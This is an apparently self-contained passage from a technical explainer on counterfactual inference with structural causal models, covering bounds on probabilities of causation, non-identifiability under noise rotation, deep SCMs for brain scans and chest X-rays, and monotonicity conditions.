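Under the theorem, the lower level does not determine every higher-level answer exactly, but the remaining uncertainty may be small. If a copying mechanism fails once in a billion cases, the ambiguity is about one in a billion. An assumption can also be reasonable even if the SCMs that satisfy it have measure zero. For example, the SCMs in which a treatment harms nobody have measure zero, yet a doctor may have good reason to believe that a particular treatment is harmless. Bareinboim and colleagues say that causal inference is still possible, but that data must be combined with assumptions, such as a causal graph.

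A more powerful network does not remove the need for causal assumptions. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built SCMs out of neural networks and proved that for any SCM over variables with finitely many values, some network of this kind matches its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. They also proved that fitting such a network to the observed data almost never guarantees that it matches the interventional and counterfactual distributions, because networks that fit the data equally well can differ on these.

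Bareinboim and colleagues consider a treatment that has no effect on average: the survival rate is 50% with or without it. Suppose a patient took it and died. In one model the treatment does nothing for anyone, so she would have died anyway. In another it saves half the patients and kills the other half, so she would have survived without it. No experiment on the treatment can distinguish the two models.

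*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information is missing in such cases by combining many of them. Each case is a pair of variables, a random yes-or-no input and a random yes-or-no output, and the input either does nothing to the output or flips it. With $m$ pairs there are $2^m$ possible models, all with identical results for every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. Specifying the counterfactual answers therefore takes about $m$ extra bits, one per pair. If each output may depend on any combination of the inputs, the number of extra bits grows with the square of the number of variables.

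Knowing the causal graph would help in Emadi's models, because an input with no effect on the output has no arrow to it. Emadi shows that the graph and observational data determine the interventional distributions when the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has positive probability. But knowing these distributions is not enough to settle counterfactuals, because in Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's example, the data and the graph determine both interventional distributions but not the individual's counterfactual outcome.

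### What a randomised trial leaves open

Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it. It is tempting to conclude that the treatment makes the difference for 20% of patients. But a trial shows each patient under only one option, and several mixtures of patients would produce the same two percentages. These are the extremes:

| The patient would recover | Fewest patients helped | Most patients helped |
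|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 50% | 20% |
| Only with treatment | 20% | 50% |
| Only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| In neither case | 30% | 0% |

The first two rows add up to 70% in both columns, and the first and third rows add up to 50%, so both columns fit the trial. Any weighted average of the columns fits it too, so the share of patients who recover only if treated can be anywhere from 20% to 50%. If that share is 50%, the treatment also prevents 30% of patients from recovering.

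Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula:

$$\max\big[0,\ P(Y(1)=1) - P(Y(0)=1)\big] \;\le\; P\big(Y(1)=1,\, Y(0)=0\big) \;\le\; \min\big[P(Y(1)=1),\ P(Y(0)=0)\big].$$

These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without further data or assumptions. Replacing weak with strong ignorability does not change them.

The range can be wider for an individual. Out of 100 patients, 50 would not recover without treatment, and between 20 and 50 of those would recover with it. An untreated patient who did not recover therefore had a 40% to 100% chance of recovering with treatment.

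The range also matters in court. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a person's disease only if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, if there is no confounding, a doubled risk guarantees that at least half of the exposed cases would not have occurred without the exposure. But the share can also be that high when the risk increases by less. If 70% of exposed people and 50% of unexposed people fell ill, the risk would be 1.4 times as high, and the share of exposed cases due to the exposure could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

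Covariates can narrow the range. Suppose that in the trial 90% of men recover with treatment and 80% without, while for women the rates are 50% and 20%. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall rates are still 70% and 50%. The treatment helps between 10% and 20% of men and between 30% and 50% of women, so it helps between 20% and 35% of people overall.

Tian and Pearl show that records of what patients choose for themselves can also narrow the range, and *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) explains that some combinations of trial results and records leave a single value. Two invented cases show how, using the original trial without the split by sex. In the first, 60% of patients choose the treatment and all of them recover, while 40% decline it and none recover. The treatment cannot have harmed those who recovered with it, and it could not have harmed those who failed to recover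 without it. Nobody is in the third row of the table, so the left-hand column is correct and the share helped is exactly 20%. In the second case, every patient recovers when left to choose, so nobody is in the bottom row and the share helped is exactly 50%.

In both cases the records help because the patients' choices depended on how they would fare, which violates ignorability. If treatment in the records had been ignorable, the records would have added nothing to the trial's results.

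Models that fit the same data can disagree more about numerical outcomes than about yes-or-no ones. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounds to numerical outcomes, and they can be wide. In the earlier tutoring example, untutored scores centre on 50 and tutored scores on 60, both with a standard deviation of 5. If we know only these two bell curves, then among tutored pupils who scored at least 60, the share who would have scored below 50 without tutoring could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Assuming that tutoring never lowers anyone's score reduces the upper bound only to 95%, because the assumption restricts the direction of the effect but not its size.

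Chaoge and colleagues therefore model the dependence between the two outcomes with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. In a Gaussian copula, the parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between a pupil's two scores. It cannot be estimated from data, because nobody observes both scores for the same pupil, but a teacher may be confident that pupils who do well without tutoring also tend to do well with it. Requiring $\rho \ge 0$ narrows the range to 0–50%. For the pupil who scored 47 without tutoring, the expected tutored score is $60 - 3\rho$, which is 57 if the scores are perfectly correlated and 60 if they are uncorrelated.

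### Rotating the noise

When the outcome and the noise are each a single number, assuming that the outcome rises with the noise can make the counterfactual unique, as a later section explains. An image or a set of medical measurements needs noise with many dimensions, which can be rearranged in many more ways without changing the data.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that fitting the data does not settle an individual counterfactual, using noise $U$ made of two independent standard normal variables. Let $f(U, T)$ be the true mechanism. An alternative mechanism equals $f(U, T)$ for some treatment values and $f(R(U), T)$ for the rest, where $R$ is a rotation of the plane. Since $R(U)$ has the same distribution as $U$, both mechanisms produce the same outcome distribution under every treatment. But suppose we observe a unit under a treatment in the first group and want its outcome under a treatment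 in the second. The alternative mechanism rotates the unit's noise before applying $f$, so it generally gives a different answer. The two mechanisms can agree for every rotation only if $f$ depends on $U$ only through its distance from the origin, in which case a single noise variable would have been enough.

Suppose, for example, that we record blood pressure and heart rate in standard deviations from the average of a patient's treatment group, and that the two measurements are uncorrelated and jointly normal in both groups. One untreated patient has blood pressure 2 standard deviations above average and an average heart rate. If the treatment leaves the noise unchanged, she would also have had blood pressure 2 above average and an average heart rate with treatment. If it rotates the noise by 90 degrees, she would have had average blood pressure and a heart rate 2 above average. Both versions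 predict the same distribution of measurements for the treated group, and so does every rotation in between.

The argument does not depend on the noise being normal, because a model can transform normal noise into other distributions. It holds even with unlimited data, a known graph and no hidden confounders. Requiring the mechanism to be invertible does not exclude the alternative models, since a rotation is invertible. In image editing, a model can learn the distribution of smiling faces perfectly and still generate the wrong smile for a particular person.

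World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) warns that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator if it does not preserve hidden state or causal structure. The paper calls for world models to test their understanding through counterfactual simulation. When a robot can still try an action, the result can be compared with the prediction, but no such check is possible for what would have happened in an episode that is already over.

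### Measuring how far the answers can differ

Proving identifiability for each new set of assumptions is laborious, and in practice an approximate answer may be good enough. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose a numerical check. They first train a generative model in the usual way, building in whatever the researcher is willing to assume about the mechanism. They then train a second model under the same assumptions, which must fit the data as well as the first while giving counterfactuals as different from the first model's as possible:

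$$\theta_2 = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \text{Disagreement}(\theta, \theta_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(\theta) = \text{Loss}(\theta_1).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' parameters, and the loss measures how badly a model fits the data. The second model represents the worst case, a possible truth whose answers differ as much as they can from the first model's. Direct optimisation was unstable because the disagreement could grow without limit. The solution was to set a series of target levels of disagreement and watch for the point at which the fit began to deteriorate.

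They tried this on two synthetic problems, scaling the error so that 1 is the average squared difference between a unit's actual outcome and its counterfactual. In the identifiable one, taken from Pawlowski and colleagues, an image's brightness depends on stroke thickness and a single noise variable. They used a normalising flow with the correct functional form. Its fit worsened as soon as they required any disagreement, so they found no rival model.

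For the non-identifiable case, the true mechanism was a randomly initialised neural network with two noise variables and a two-dimensional outcome. The models were generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce data that a second network can't tell from real data. The rival model's counterfactuals could differ from the first model's by an error of about 1 before its fit to the data got worse. That error is as large as the one from assuming that the treatment has no effect and returning each unit's observed outcome as its counterfactual.

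A large disagreement is strong evidence of a problem, because the check has produced a rival model that fits the data, but a small one is weaker evidence that there is no problem, since the optimiser may have missed a rival. In the identifiable case, the two models also agreed in large part because the flow's form allowed little besides the correct answer. If that form had been wrong, they could have agreed on a wrong answer.

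## How does a deep structural causal model generate a counterfactual?

A deep structural causal model (deep SCM) is an SCM whose equations are neural networks. The researcher draws the causal graph and assumes that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. The networks learn the equations from data, and the model then generates counterfactuals by abduction, action and prediction. Pawlowski and colleagues introduced the approach and tested it on handwritten digits and brain scans.

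### One generative model per variable

When the noise terms are independent, the causal factorisation splits the learning problem into one part per variable. Let $\mathrm{pa}_k$ stand for the direct causes of $x_k$, also known as its parents. Then

$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(x_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k).$$

Each term involves a single mechanism, so each variable can have its own conditional generative model that takes the variable's parents as inputs. Abduction also splits by variable, because a variable's noise enters only its own equation. A model can therefore infer the noise from the variable and its parents, provided the data include all of them.

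Pawlowski and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism, which recover the noise in different ways. An invertible mechanism is a conditional normalising flow, $x = f(\varepsilon; \mathrm{pa})$. Running it backwards gives the noise exactly, and training maximises the likelihood itself:

$$\log P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) = \log p(\varepsilon) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|, \qquad \varepsilon = f^{-1}(x; \mathrm{pa}).$$

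The determinant term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the noise. Flows work well for single numbers such as age, but they need a lot of computation for images, because the noise must have as many dimensions as the image has pixels and every layer must operate at that size.

For images they therefore use an amortised explicit mechanism, a variational autoencoder with two kinds of noise. A short code $z$ (100 numbers for a brain scan) determines the overall structure, and $u$ holds one number per pixel for the detail. The decoder turns $z$ and the parents into an average image $\mu(z; \mathrm{pa})$, and the final image is $\mu + \sigma u$. Abduction runs the encoder to get a distribution $Q$ over codes, draws a code, and solves for $u = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. "Amortised" means that one encoder, trained once, does this for every image. The exact likelihood is out of reach, so training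 maximises a lower bound on it:

$$\log P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) \ \ge\ E_{z \sim Q}\big[\log P(x \mid z, \mathrm{pa})\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(z \mid x, \mathrm{pa}) \,\|\, P(z)\big].$$

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty that grows with the amount of information the code carries about the image.

An amortised implicit mechanism is trained without a likelihood, against a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images paired with their encoded noise from generated images paired with the noise that produced them. When it can no longer do so, the encoder approximately inverts the generator. But many adversarial models have no encoder. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, that such models must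 use rejection sampling, which draws noise at random and keeps only the draws that reproduce the observation. Almost no draw would reproduce a whole image.

### A brain scan from start to finish

The brain-scan model of Pawlowski and colleagues uses 13,750 scans from UK Biobank, a British health database, each reduced to one slice of 64 by 64 pixels. In their graph, age and sex affect brain volume. Age and brain volume affect the volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and both volumes affect the image. Flows model age and the volumes, and a variational autoencoder models the image.

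One counterfactual question is how the scan of a 60-year-old woman with a brain volume of 1,100 ml and a ventricle volume of 36 ml would look if her brain volume were 1,000 ml. The numbers are invented, but the equations have the form the model uses.

Abduction starts with the measurements. The ventricle flow models the logarithm of ventricle volume as normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on age and brain volume. If the mean is $\ln 30$ and the standard deviation is 0.4 for a 60-year-old with a 1,100 ml brain, her ventricle noise is $(\ln 36 - \ln 30)/0.4 \approx 0.46$. The flows for age and brain volume give their noise in the same way. For the image, the encoder takes the scan and both volumes and returns a code $z$, and the difference between the decoder's image and the real scan gives $u$.

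The action step replaces the brain-volume equation with the constant 1,000 ml. Her age and sex stay the same because brain volume affects neither. Her brain-volume noise is no longer needed because the equation that used it is gone.

Prediction works down the graph. If the centre for a 60-year-old with a 1,000 ml brain is $\ln 27$, with the same spread, her new ventricle volume is $27 \times e^{0.4 \times 0.46} \approx 32.4$ ml. Her ventricles are still 20% larger than is typical for someone of her age and brain volume. The decoder then renders the same code twice, with the new volumes and with the old ones. The model fixes $\sigma$, so the counterfactual scan is

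$$\tilde{x} = x + \mu(z;\, 1000,\, 32.4) - \mu(z;\, 1100,\, 36).$$

If a pixel at the brain's edge has brightness 140 in the scan, and the decoder gives it 132 with the old volumes and 40 with the new ones, its counterfactual brightness is 40 + (140 − 132) = 48. Fine details that the decoder cannot reproduce, such as the exact folds of the cortex, carry over from the original scan. An ordinary conditional generator would return the decoder's blurry average or add new random pixel noise to it.

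A question about age would also use the brain-volume noise, because changing age changes brain volume. Age and brain volume both affect ventricle volume, and the two volumes affect the image. In the published examples, a higher age gave a smaller brain with slightly larger ventricles, whereas changing brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles. There are no true counterfactual scans to compare these with, but Pawlowski and colleagues suggest approximating them for age by scanning the same person again some years later.

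### A decoder that ignores the changed parent

The prediction step assumes that the decoder responds when the volumes change and the code stays the same. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* that the decoder may not respond, even in a model that responds correctly to the parents when it draws a new image from a random code. They call this problem ignored counterfactual conditioning.

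The likely reason is that brain volume is visible in the scan, so the code can carry it too, alongside the explicit input. During training, the code and the parents always come from the same image and agree, so the decoder can rely on either. Only counterfactual generation combines an old code with a new parent. An experiment on handwritten digits fits this explanation. When the original design was used to change which digit an image showed, a classifier recognised the requested digit 83% of the time. Tripling the penalty on the information in the code raised this to 98%, but nearly doubled the error in setting the digit's brightness.

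They made two changes. One was a hierarchical variational autoencoder, with many layers of codes, which produces sharp scans at 192 by 192 pixels. The other was an extra stage of counterfactual training:

1. Train all the mechanisms on the observed data, along with a predictor for each parent that estimates its value from an image.
2. Take a training image, draw a new value for one parent from that parent's overall distribution, and generate the counterfactual image.
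3. Run the predictor on the result, and adjust the image mechanism so that the predictor gives the new value a higher probability.

The predictors and the other mechanisms stay frozen during this stage. Fine-tuning could still spoil the fit to real images, so it is a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\ E\Big[-\sum_k \log q_k(\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}_k \mid \tilde{x})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\theta, \phi) \le c.$$

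Here $q_k$ is the predictor for parent $k$, $\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}_k$ is the new value, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the decoder and encoder. $F$ is the negative of the lower bound used in training, and $c$ is the value of $F$ before fine-tuning.

On 3,500 test scans, the average gap between requested and predicted volume fell from 64 to 25 ml for the brain and from 3.9 to 1.8 ml for the ventricles. On chest X-rays, the counterfactuals changed whether a patient had a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The predictor's AUC for telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.72 to 0.98.

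Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the same kind of predictor guided the fine-tuning and scored the results. The training also doesn't determine which counterfactual scan belongs to which person. A predictor can confirm that a scan shows a 1,000 ml brain, but many different scans meet that condition, and only one of them is the correct counterfactual for this woman.

### Noise lost when a diffusion model runs backwards

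Diffusion models make sharper images than variational autoencoders, but they generate in many small steps, and abduction has to run those steps in reverse. The usual method is only approximate because it assumes that the network's estimate of the noise stays the same from one step to the next, when it changes slightly.

As a toy model of this effect, suppose each of ten generation steps shrinks a number by a tenth of its current value, which multiplies it by 0.9. An exact reversal would divide by 0.9 at each step, but the approximate reversal adds a tenth of the current value, which multiplies by 1.1. Since $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, each pair of reversal and generation steps loses 1%, and a starting value of 100 comes back as 90.4. If generation instead takes a hundred steps that each shrink the number by 1%, 100 comes back as 99.0.

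Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, prove that the loss per step in a standard diffusion sampler shrinks with the square of the step size but is not zero. More training data would not remove it. They replace the sampler with one that combines the noise estimates from two neighbouring steps and whose encoding equations are the exact algebraic inverse of its decoding equations. They also bound the expected squared error of a counterfactual:

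$$E\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 \ \le\ 2\,E[\text{reconstruction error}] + 2L^2\,E[\text{latent error}].$$

The reconstruction error is the difference between an outcome and the result of encoding and then decoding it, and it is zero with the exact sampler. The latent error is the distance between the noise inferred from the observed outcome and the noise the model would infer from the true counterfactual outcome. $L$ limits how much the decoder can amplify the latent error.

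They argue that the latent error shrinks as the network fits the data better, but this requires further restrictions on the mechanism. In the earlier example of blood pressure and heart rate, if the treatment rotates a patient's noise by 90 degrees, the latent error stays large even with a perfect fit and an exact sampler. An exact round trip guarantees that a model returns the original image when nothing changes, but not that it gets the changed image right.

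### Chest X-rays from pretrained image models

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train these models from scratch. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt large pretrained generators into image mechanisms. The image's parents are the patient's age and sex, whether there is a pleural effusion, and the view (whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front).

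Their model, RadCF, compresses an X-ray with an autoencoder and then uses flow matching to carry the compressed version to noise and back. Abduction runs the flow to noise with the patient's actual parents, and prediction runs it back with the changed ones. They compared this design with three others on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using separate classifiers to judge whether each edit had worked:

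| Image mechanism | View changed | Effusion changed | Sex changed | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder with counterfactual training | 97.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 22.5 years |
| Diffusion model | 95.7% | 33.8% | 74.3% | 15.5 years |
| Flow on the full image | 98.4% | 49.7% | 81.8% | 15.2 years |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 65.9% | 96.4% | 9.4 years |

Counterfactual training gave by far the best effusion edits, but the classifier recognised the patient's original sex in only 77% of the edited images, against 97% for RadCF, and the images were much less realistic. It also did little to improve age edits. The measured success rate for effusion depends heavily on which classifier is used. With six independently trained public classifiers, it was 32–47% for RadCF and 63–77% for the counterfactually trained autoencoder. All six ranked the methods in nearly the same order, so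 counterfactual training does improve effusion edits, though the 99% figure is too high.

Xing and colleagues started with a RadCF model trained on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They adapted it to the NIH images by training 24 million new parameters in the flow, which has 766 million in all, and updating the autoencoder. With only 5% of the NIH training images, the adapted model changed the view correctly 99% of the time, against 68% for a model trained from scratch on the same images, and sex 91% of the time, against 56%. Adaptation did not help with effusion, which affects a small region. With 10% of the images, the adapted model changed effusion correctly 43% of the time, against 74% for the model trained from scratch.

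The Stanford autoencoder had to be updated for images from a different hospital. Without the update, the model distorted NIH X-rays even when no change was requested. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 200 cut the loss in the flow's own round trip about tenfold, but no number of steps could restore detail the autoencoder had already discarded. An exactly invertible sampler therefore fixes only part of the abduction loss in models that work on compressed images.

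They also adapted RadEdit, a text-to-image model for radiology, by replacing its text input with the list of parents. A comparison with SDXL, a general image generator that they steered with text alone, shows why explicit parents help. SDXL changed the effusion status in 78% of images, but the classifier no longer recognised the patient's sex in 32% of them. The adapted RadEdit changed effusion status in 68%, and the classifier stopped recognising the patient's sex in only 2%. However, RadEdit changed sex on request in only 55%.

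Every deep SCM assumes that the noise is independent of the parents, so the noise inferred by abduction should contain no information about them. Xing and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the parents from the inferred noise of an adapted model, and reached an AUC of 0.97 for view, 0.76 for sex and 0.57 for effusion. The inferred noise therefore still contains information about the original view, which allows a decoder to ignore a new one.

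Imperfect counterfactuals can still help test other models. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues built training sets with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion, which an effusion classifier could use as a shortcut. They then changed the view in each test image and checked whether the classifier's diagnosis changed. The share of changed diagnoses rose from 11% with no added correlation to 47% with the strongest. In a second experiment with the strongest correlation, adding view-changed images to the training set cut that share from 59% to 12%. They used different generators for the training and test images so that the classifier could not do well on the test by learning one generator's artifacts.

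### Errors that travel along the graph

Most of these tests change one parent and hold the others fixed, so they examine only the image mechanism. A full counterfactual also depends on every mechanism between the intervention and the image. Suppose ten more years of age would shrink a brain by 30 ml, but the age-to-brain-volume network has learned a decrease of only 20 ml. The ventricle network then receives a brain volume that is 10 ml too high and, at the rate in the earlier example, makes the ventricles about 0.3 ml too large. Even a perfect image mechanism would reproduce both errors in the image.

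Pawlowski and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out one arrow in an experiment with images of digits. They generated the digits so that making the strokes thicker also makes them brighter, so they knew the true counterfactuals. When they increased the thickness, the full model's images differed from the true ones by 17.6 per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness was off by 31.8, because it thickened the strokes but left their brightness alone. A model whose image did not depend on either variable was off by 41.6.

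The model without the arrow still had the better overall fit, with a lower bound on the log-likelihood of $-5{,}527$ against $-5{,}693$ for the full model. The full model predicted brightness better, but the image term is so much larger that a small difference in it outweighed this gain. Choosing by overall fit would therefore have selected the model with worse counterfactuals.

Xing and colleagues tried a longer causal path on real X-rays. In their graph, age affects effusion, and effusion affects the view, because very ill patients often cannot stand for the usual X-ray. They changed effusion in 1,500 images, and under their graph the view also had to change in 307 of them. In those 307 images, the effusion edits succeeded 82.7% of the time whether or not the view changed too, but changing both made the images less realistic and harder to change back to the originals. They could not test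 the path from age, because changing age altered too few effusions in their fitted model.

### Training with missing labels

A model with one mechanism per variable normally needs every variable's value for every training image, but medical records often have gaps. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*, Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024) add networks that predict missing labels from the image. Training begins with only the labelled images, so that the predictors are fairly accurate before the model relies on them. It also gives less weight to images whose predicted labels are uncertain. The same predictors fill in missing values when the model generates a counterfactual for a patient with incomplete records.

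Under the causal graph, changing an effect should not change its cause, so training also penalises any counterfactual image for which the predictor outputs a different value of the cause.

They tested this on 50,000 chest X-rays. With 10% of the labels, the AUC for effusion edits was 0.70, against 0.55 for a hierarchical autoencoder trained only on the labelled images. With 30%, it was 0.83 against 0.68. Results were similar whether some images had all their labels and others none, or labels were missing at random. The gain was smaller for age edits, where the average error fell from 15.0 to 13.4 years with 10% of the labels. They took the graph as given and warn that a wrong graph removes any guarantee that the counterfactuals are correct.

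### What the methods assume and what they justify

Nearly all the methods in the survey by Poinsot and colleagues require a known causal graph or at least a known causal order of the variables. Only five allow hidden confounders, and most of those require knowing which variables the confounders affect. About half do not implement abduction.

The best-known guarantee is that, for a given graph, a counterfactual question has a unique answer among neural SCMs exactly when it has one among SCMs in general. Using neural networks therefore neither adds nor removes ambiguity. Poinsot and colleagues also write that without hidden confounders a causal order is sufficient to compute counterfactuals. However, the order does not make the answer unique. The two coin-flip models in the previous section share an order and have no hidden confounder, yet they give counterfactuals of 0.7 and 0.3 for the same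 unit. A unique answer requires restrictions on the form of the mechanisms.

One procedure in the survey tests for uniqueness much as Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's check does. It trains two networks on the same data and graph, one to give the largest possible answer and the other the smallest, and accepts the answer if they agree. The test assumes the graph is correct. Graphs come from experts, who can be biased, or from algorithms that infer them from data and have many known weaknesses. Only one of the surveyed methods came with an analysis of how its results change when the graph is wrong. Poinsot and colleagues recommend that researchers use these models only to produce realistic synthetic data unless experts have validated the graph.

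## Which assumptions about mechanisms make an individual counterfactual unique?

A causal graph with independent noise determines the interventional distributions, but not which outcome under one intervention goes with which outcome under another for the same unit. A unique counterfactual for each unit therefore requires restricting the form of the mechanism. When the outcome is a single number, it is enough to assume that it always rises with the noise. Researchers have extended this assumption to images and other outcomes with many dimensions in more than one way, and the extensions give different counterfactuals for the same unit.

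### Keeping the same rank

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without treatment, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 with treatment. An untreated unit has an outcome of 1, which is higher than 84% of untreated outcomes. If the outcome rises strictly with the noise under both treatments, the unit with the highest noise value comes top either way, and every other unit keeps its rank too. Our unit's treated outcome is therefore higher than 84% of treated outcomes, which puts it one standard deviation above the treated mean, at 5. In general,

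$$y^* = F_1^{-1}\big(F_0(y)\big),$$

where $F_a(y)$ is the share of outcomes under treatment $a$ that are at most $y$.

If the noise instead raises the outcome without treatment but lowers it with treatment, the ranks reverse, and the unit's outcome with treatment is 1, one standard deviation below the treated mean. Both mechanisms produce the same two bell curves, so the data fit both, as in Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's two-model example. The difference matters when deciding whom to treat, because treatment raises the outcome of 99.9% of units if ranks stay the same, but of only 84% if they reverse.

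A mechanism that decreases with the noise under both treatments again gives 5, because flipping the sign of the noise makes it an increasing one. The mechanism can go in either direction, as long as the direction is the same under every treatment.

A unit's rank is its position among units with the same values of the outcome's other direct causes. Suppose the bell curves above describe women, and men's outcomes are 2 higher under each treatment. An untreated man with an outcome of 1 is below 84% of untreated men, so his treated outcome would be 3. For a woman with the same untreated outcome, it would be 5.

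If the outcome is pass or fail, many noise values lead to the same result, so we cannot recover a unit's exact rank. If the mechanism never decreases as the noise increases, we can still determine the probability of the counterfactual outcome, such as the failing pupil's 95% chance of passing in the earlier tutoring example.

Rank preservation is a strong assumption about individuals because it means that treatment never reverses the order of two units' outcomes within a group. A drug that works only in people with a certain gene variant violates it, unless the model includes that variant.

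### Invertible mechanisms in three causal settings

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study bijective mechanisms, in which, for any given direct causes, each noise value corresponds to exactly one outcome and the reverse. Examples are $Y = g(A) + U$, and $Y = m(A) + s(A)\,U$ with $s$ always positive, where treatment also changes the spread of outcomes. They prove that two such mechanisms produce the same counterfactuals exactly when

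$$f_1(a, u) = f_2\big(a, r(u)\big) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } u,$$

where $r$ is an invertible relabelling of the noise that does not depend on $a$. Relabelling is harmless if it is the same for every treatment. The rotation in the earlier blood-pressure example changed the answer because it applied to only one treatment.

In three settings, the data determine the mechanism up to a relabelling of the noise that doesn't change the counterfactuals. In the simplest setting, nothing confounds the outcome with its direct causes. If the outcome is also a single number, the data determine the mechanism in this sense when it increases with the noise under every treatment, or decreases with the noise under every treatment.

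If there is hidden confounding, an instrument can help, meaning a variable that is unrelated to the noise and affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as a random offer of job training. The outcome must again be a single number that moves in one direction with the noise, and every noise value must be possible with every treatment. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the treatment and influence it strongly. When the offer and the treatment are both yes-or-no, strong influence means that the offer changes the chance of enrolling by at least some fixed amount at every noise level, so an offer that only changes the decisions of people who would do well anyway does not qualify.

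The remaining setting allows outcomes with many dimensions and does not need monotonicity. It requires a measured variable $Z$ that explains all the association between treatment and noise and affects the outcome only through the noise. The distribution of the noise must also vary enough with $Z$. For a $d$-dimensional outcome and any noise value $u$, there must be $d+1$ values of $Z$ for which the matrix

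$$\begin{pmatrix} p(u \mid z_1) & \nabla_u\, p(u \mid z_1) \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ p(u \mid z_{d+1}) & \nabla_u\, p(u \mid z_{d+1}) \end{pmatrix}$$

is invertible. If the noise has two dimensions and follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each $Z$ group, this works out to a simple requirement: three of the groups must have means that do not lie on one line.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested the last setting on ellipses. Each unit is an ellipse, the noise is its two axis parameters, the treatment is an angle, and the outcome is the point on the ellipse at that angle. The model has to generate the rest of the ellipse from one observed point. Their method's average error was 1%, while ordinary conditional generators that ignored the causal structure had errors of about 6,600%.

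They also simulated video streaming. The outcome is the download speed that a video player achieves, the treatment is the video quality it requests, and the noise is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity always means more speed, which gives a physical reason to believe that the mechanism increases with the noise. Their simulation supplied the true counterfactuals. They compared their estimates with those of a standard simulator, which assumes that the requested quality does not affect speed. Their squared error was 4% of the standard simulator's when players chose quality at random, 10% with an instrument, and 10% when the player's buffer level served as $Z$.

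### Two meanings of "rising" in many dimensions

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues write that it is unclear how to generalise monotonicity to multidimensional outcomes when there is no confounding. Points in a plane have no natural order, so an "increasing" function can be defined in different ways.

A triangular monotone map deals with the coordinates one at a time:

$$T(x_1, x_2) = \big(T_1(x_1),\ T_2(x_1, x_2)\big),$$

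where $T_1$ rises with $x_1$, and $T_2$ rises with $x_2$ for any fixed $x_1$. A unit keeps its rank on the first coordinate among all units, and its rank on the second among units with the same first coordinate. There is only one such map between two distributions with densities, but it depends on which coordinate comes first.

The other generalisation takes $T = \nabla\phi$, the gradient of a convex function, which satisfies

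$$\big(T(x) - T(x')\big) \cdot (x - x') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

In one dimension, this means that $T$ never decreases. In more dimensions, it means that $T$ never turns the arrow from one unit to another by more than 90 degrees. In optimal transport, this is the map that carries the first distribution to the second with the smallest average squared distance between a point and its destination. It is again unique under mild conditions, and it does not require an order of coordinates.

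Suppose that blood pressure and heart rate, both in standard deviations from the average, are independent and normal without a drug. With the drug, each still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but their correlation is 0.8. An untreated patient has blood pressure 1 above average and an average heart rate, so she is at $(1, 0)$. The maps are

$$T_{\text{tri}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{convex}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix},$$

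and both produce exactly the right distribution for treated patients.

| Rule | Her blood pressure with the drug | Her heart rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, blood pressure first | 1 | 0.8 |
| Triangular, heart rate first | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient of a convex function | 0.89 | 0.45 |

When blood pressure comes first, her blood pressure stays at 1. Her heart rate was typical of untreated patients with that blood pressure, and the typical heart rate among treated patients like her is 0.8. The convex gradient moves patients less, with an average squared distance of 0.42 compared with 0.80.

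*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) proves that the two kinds of map agree only when each coordinate of the result is a non-decreasing function of the same coordinate of the input. The matrices above show why, since the matrix of a linear convex gradient is symmetric and so can be triangular only if its off-diagonal entries are zero.

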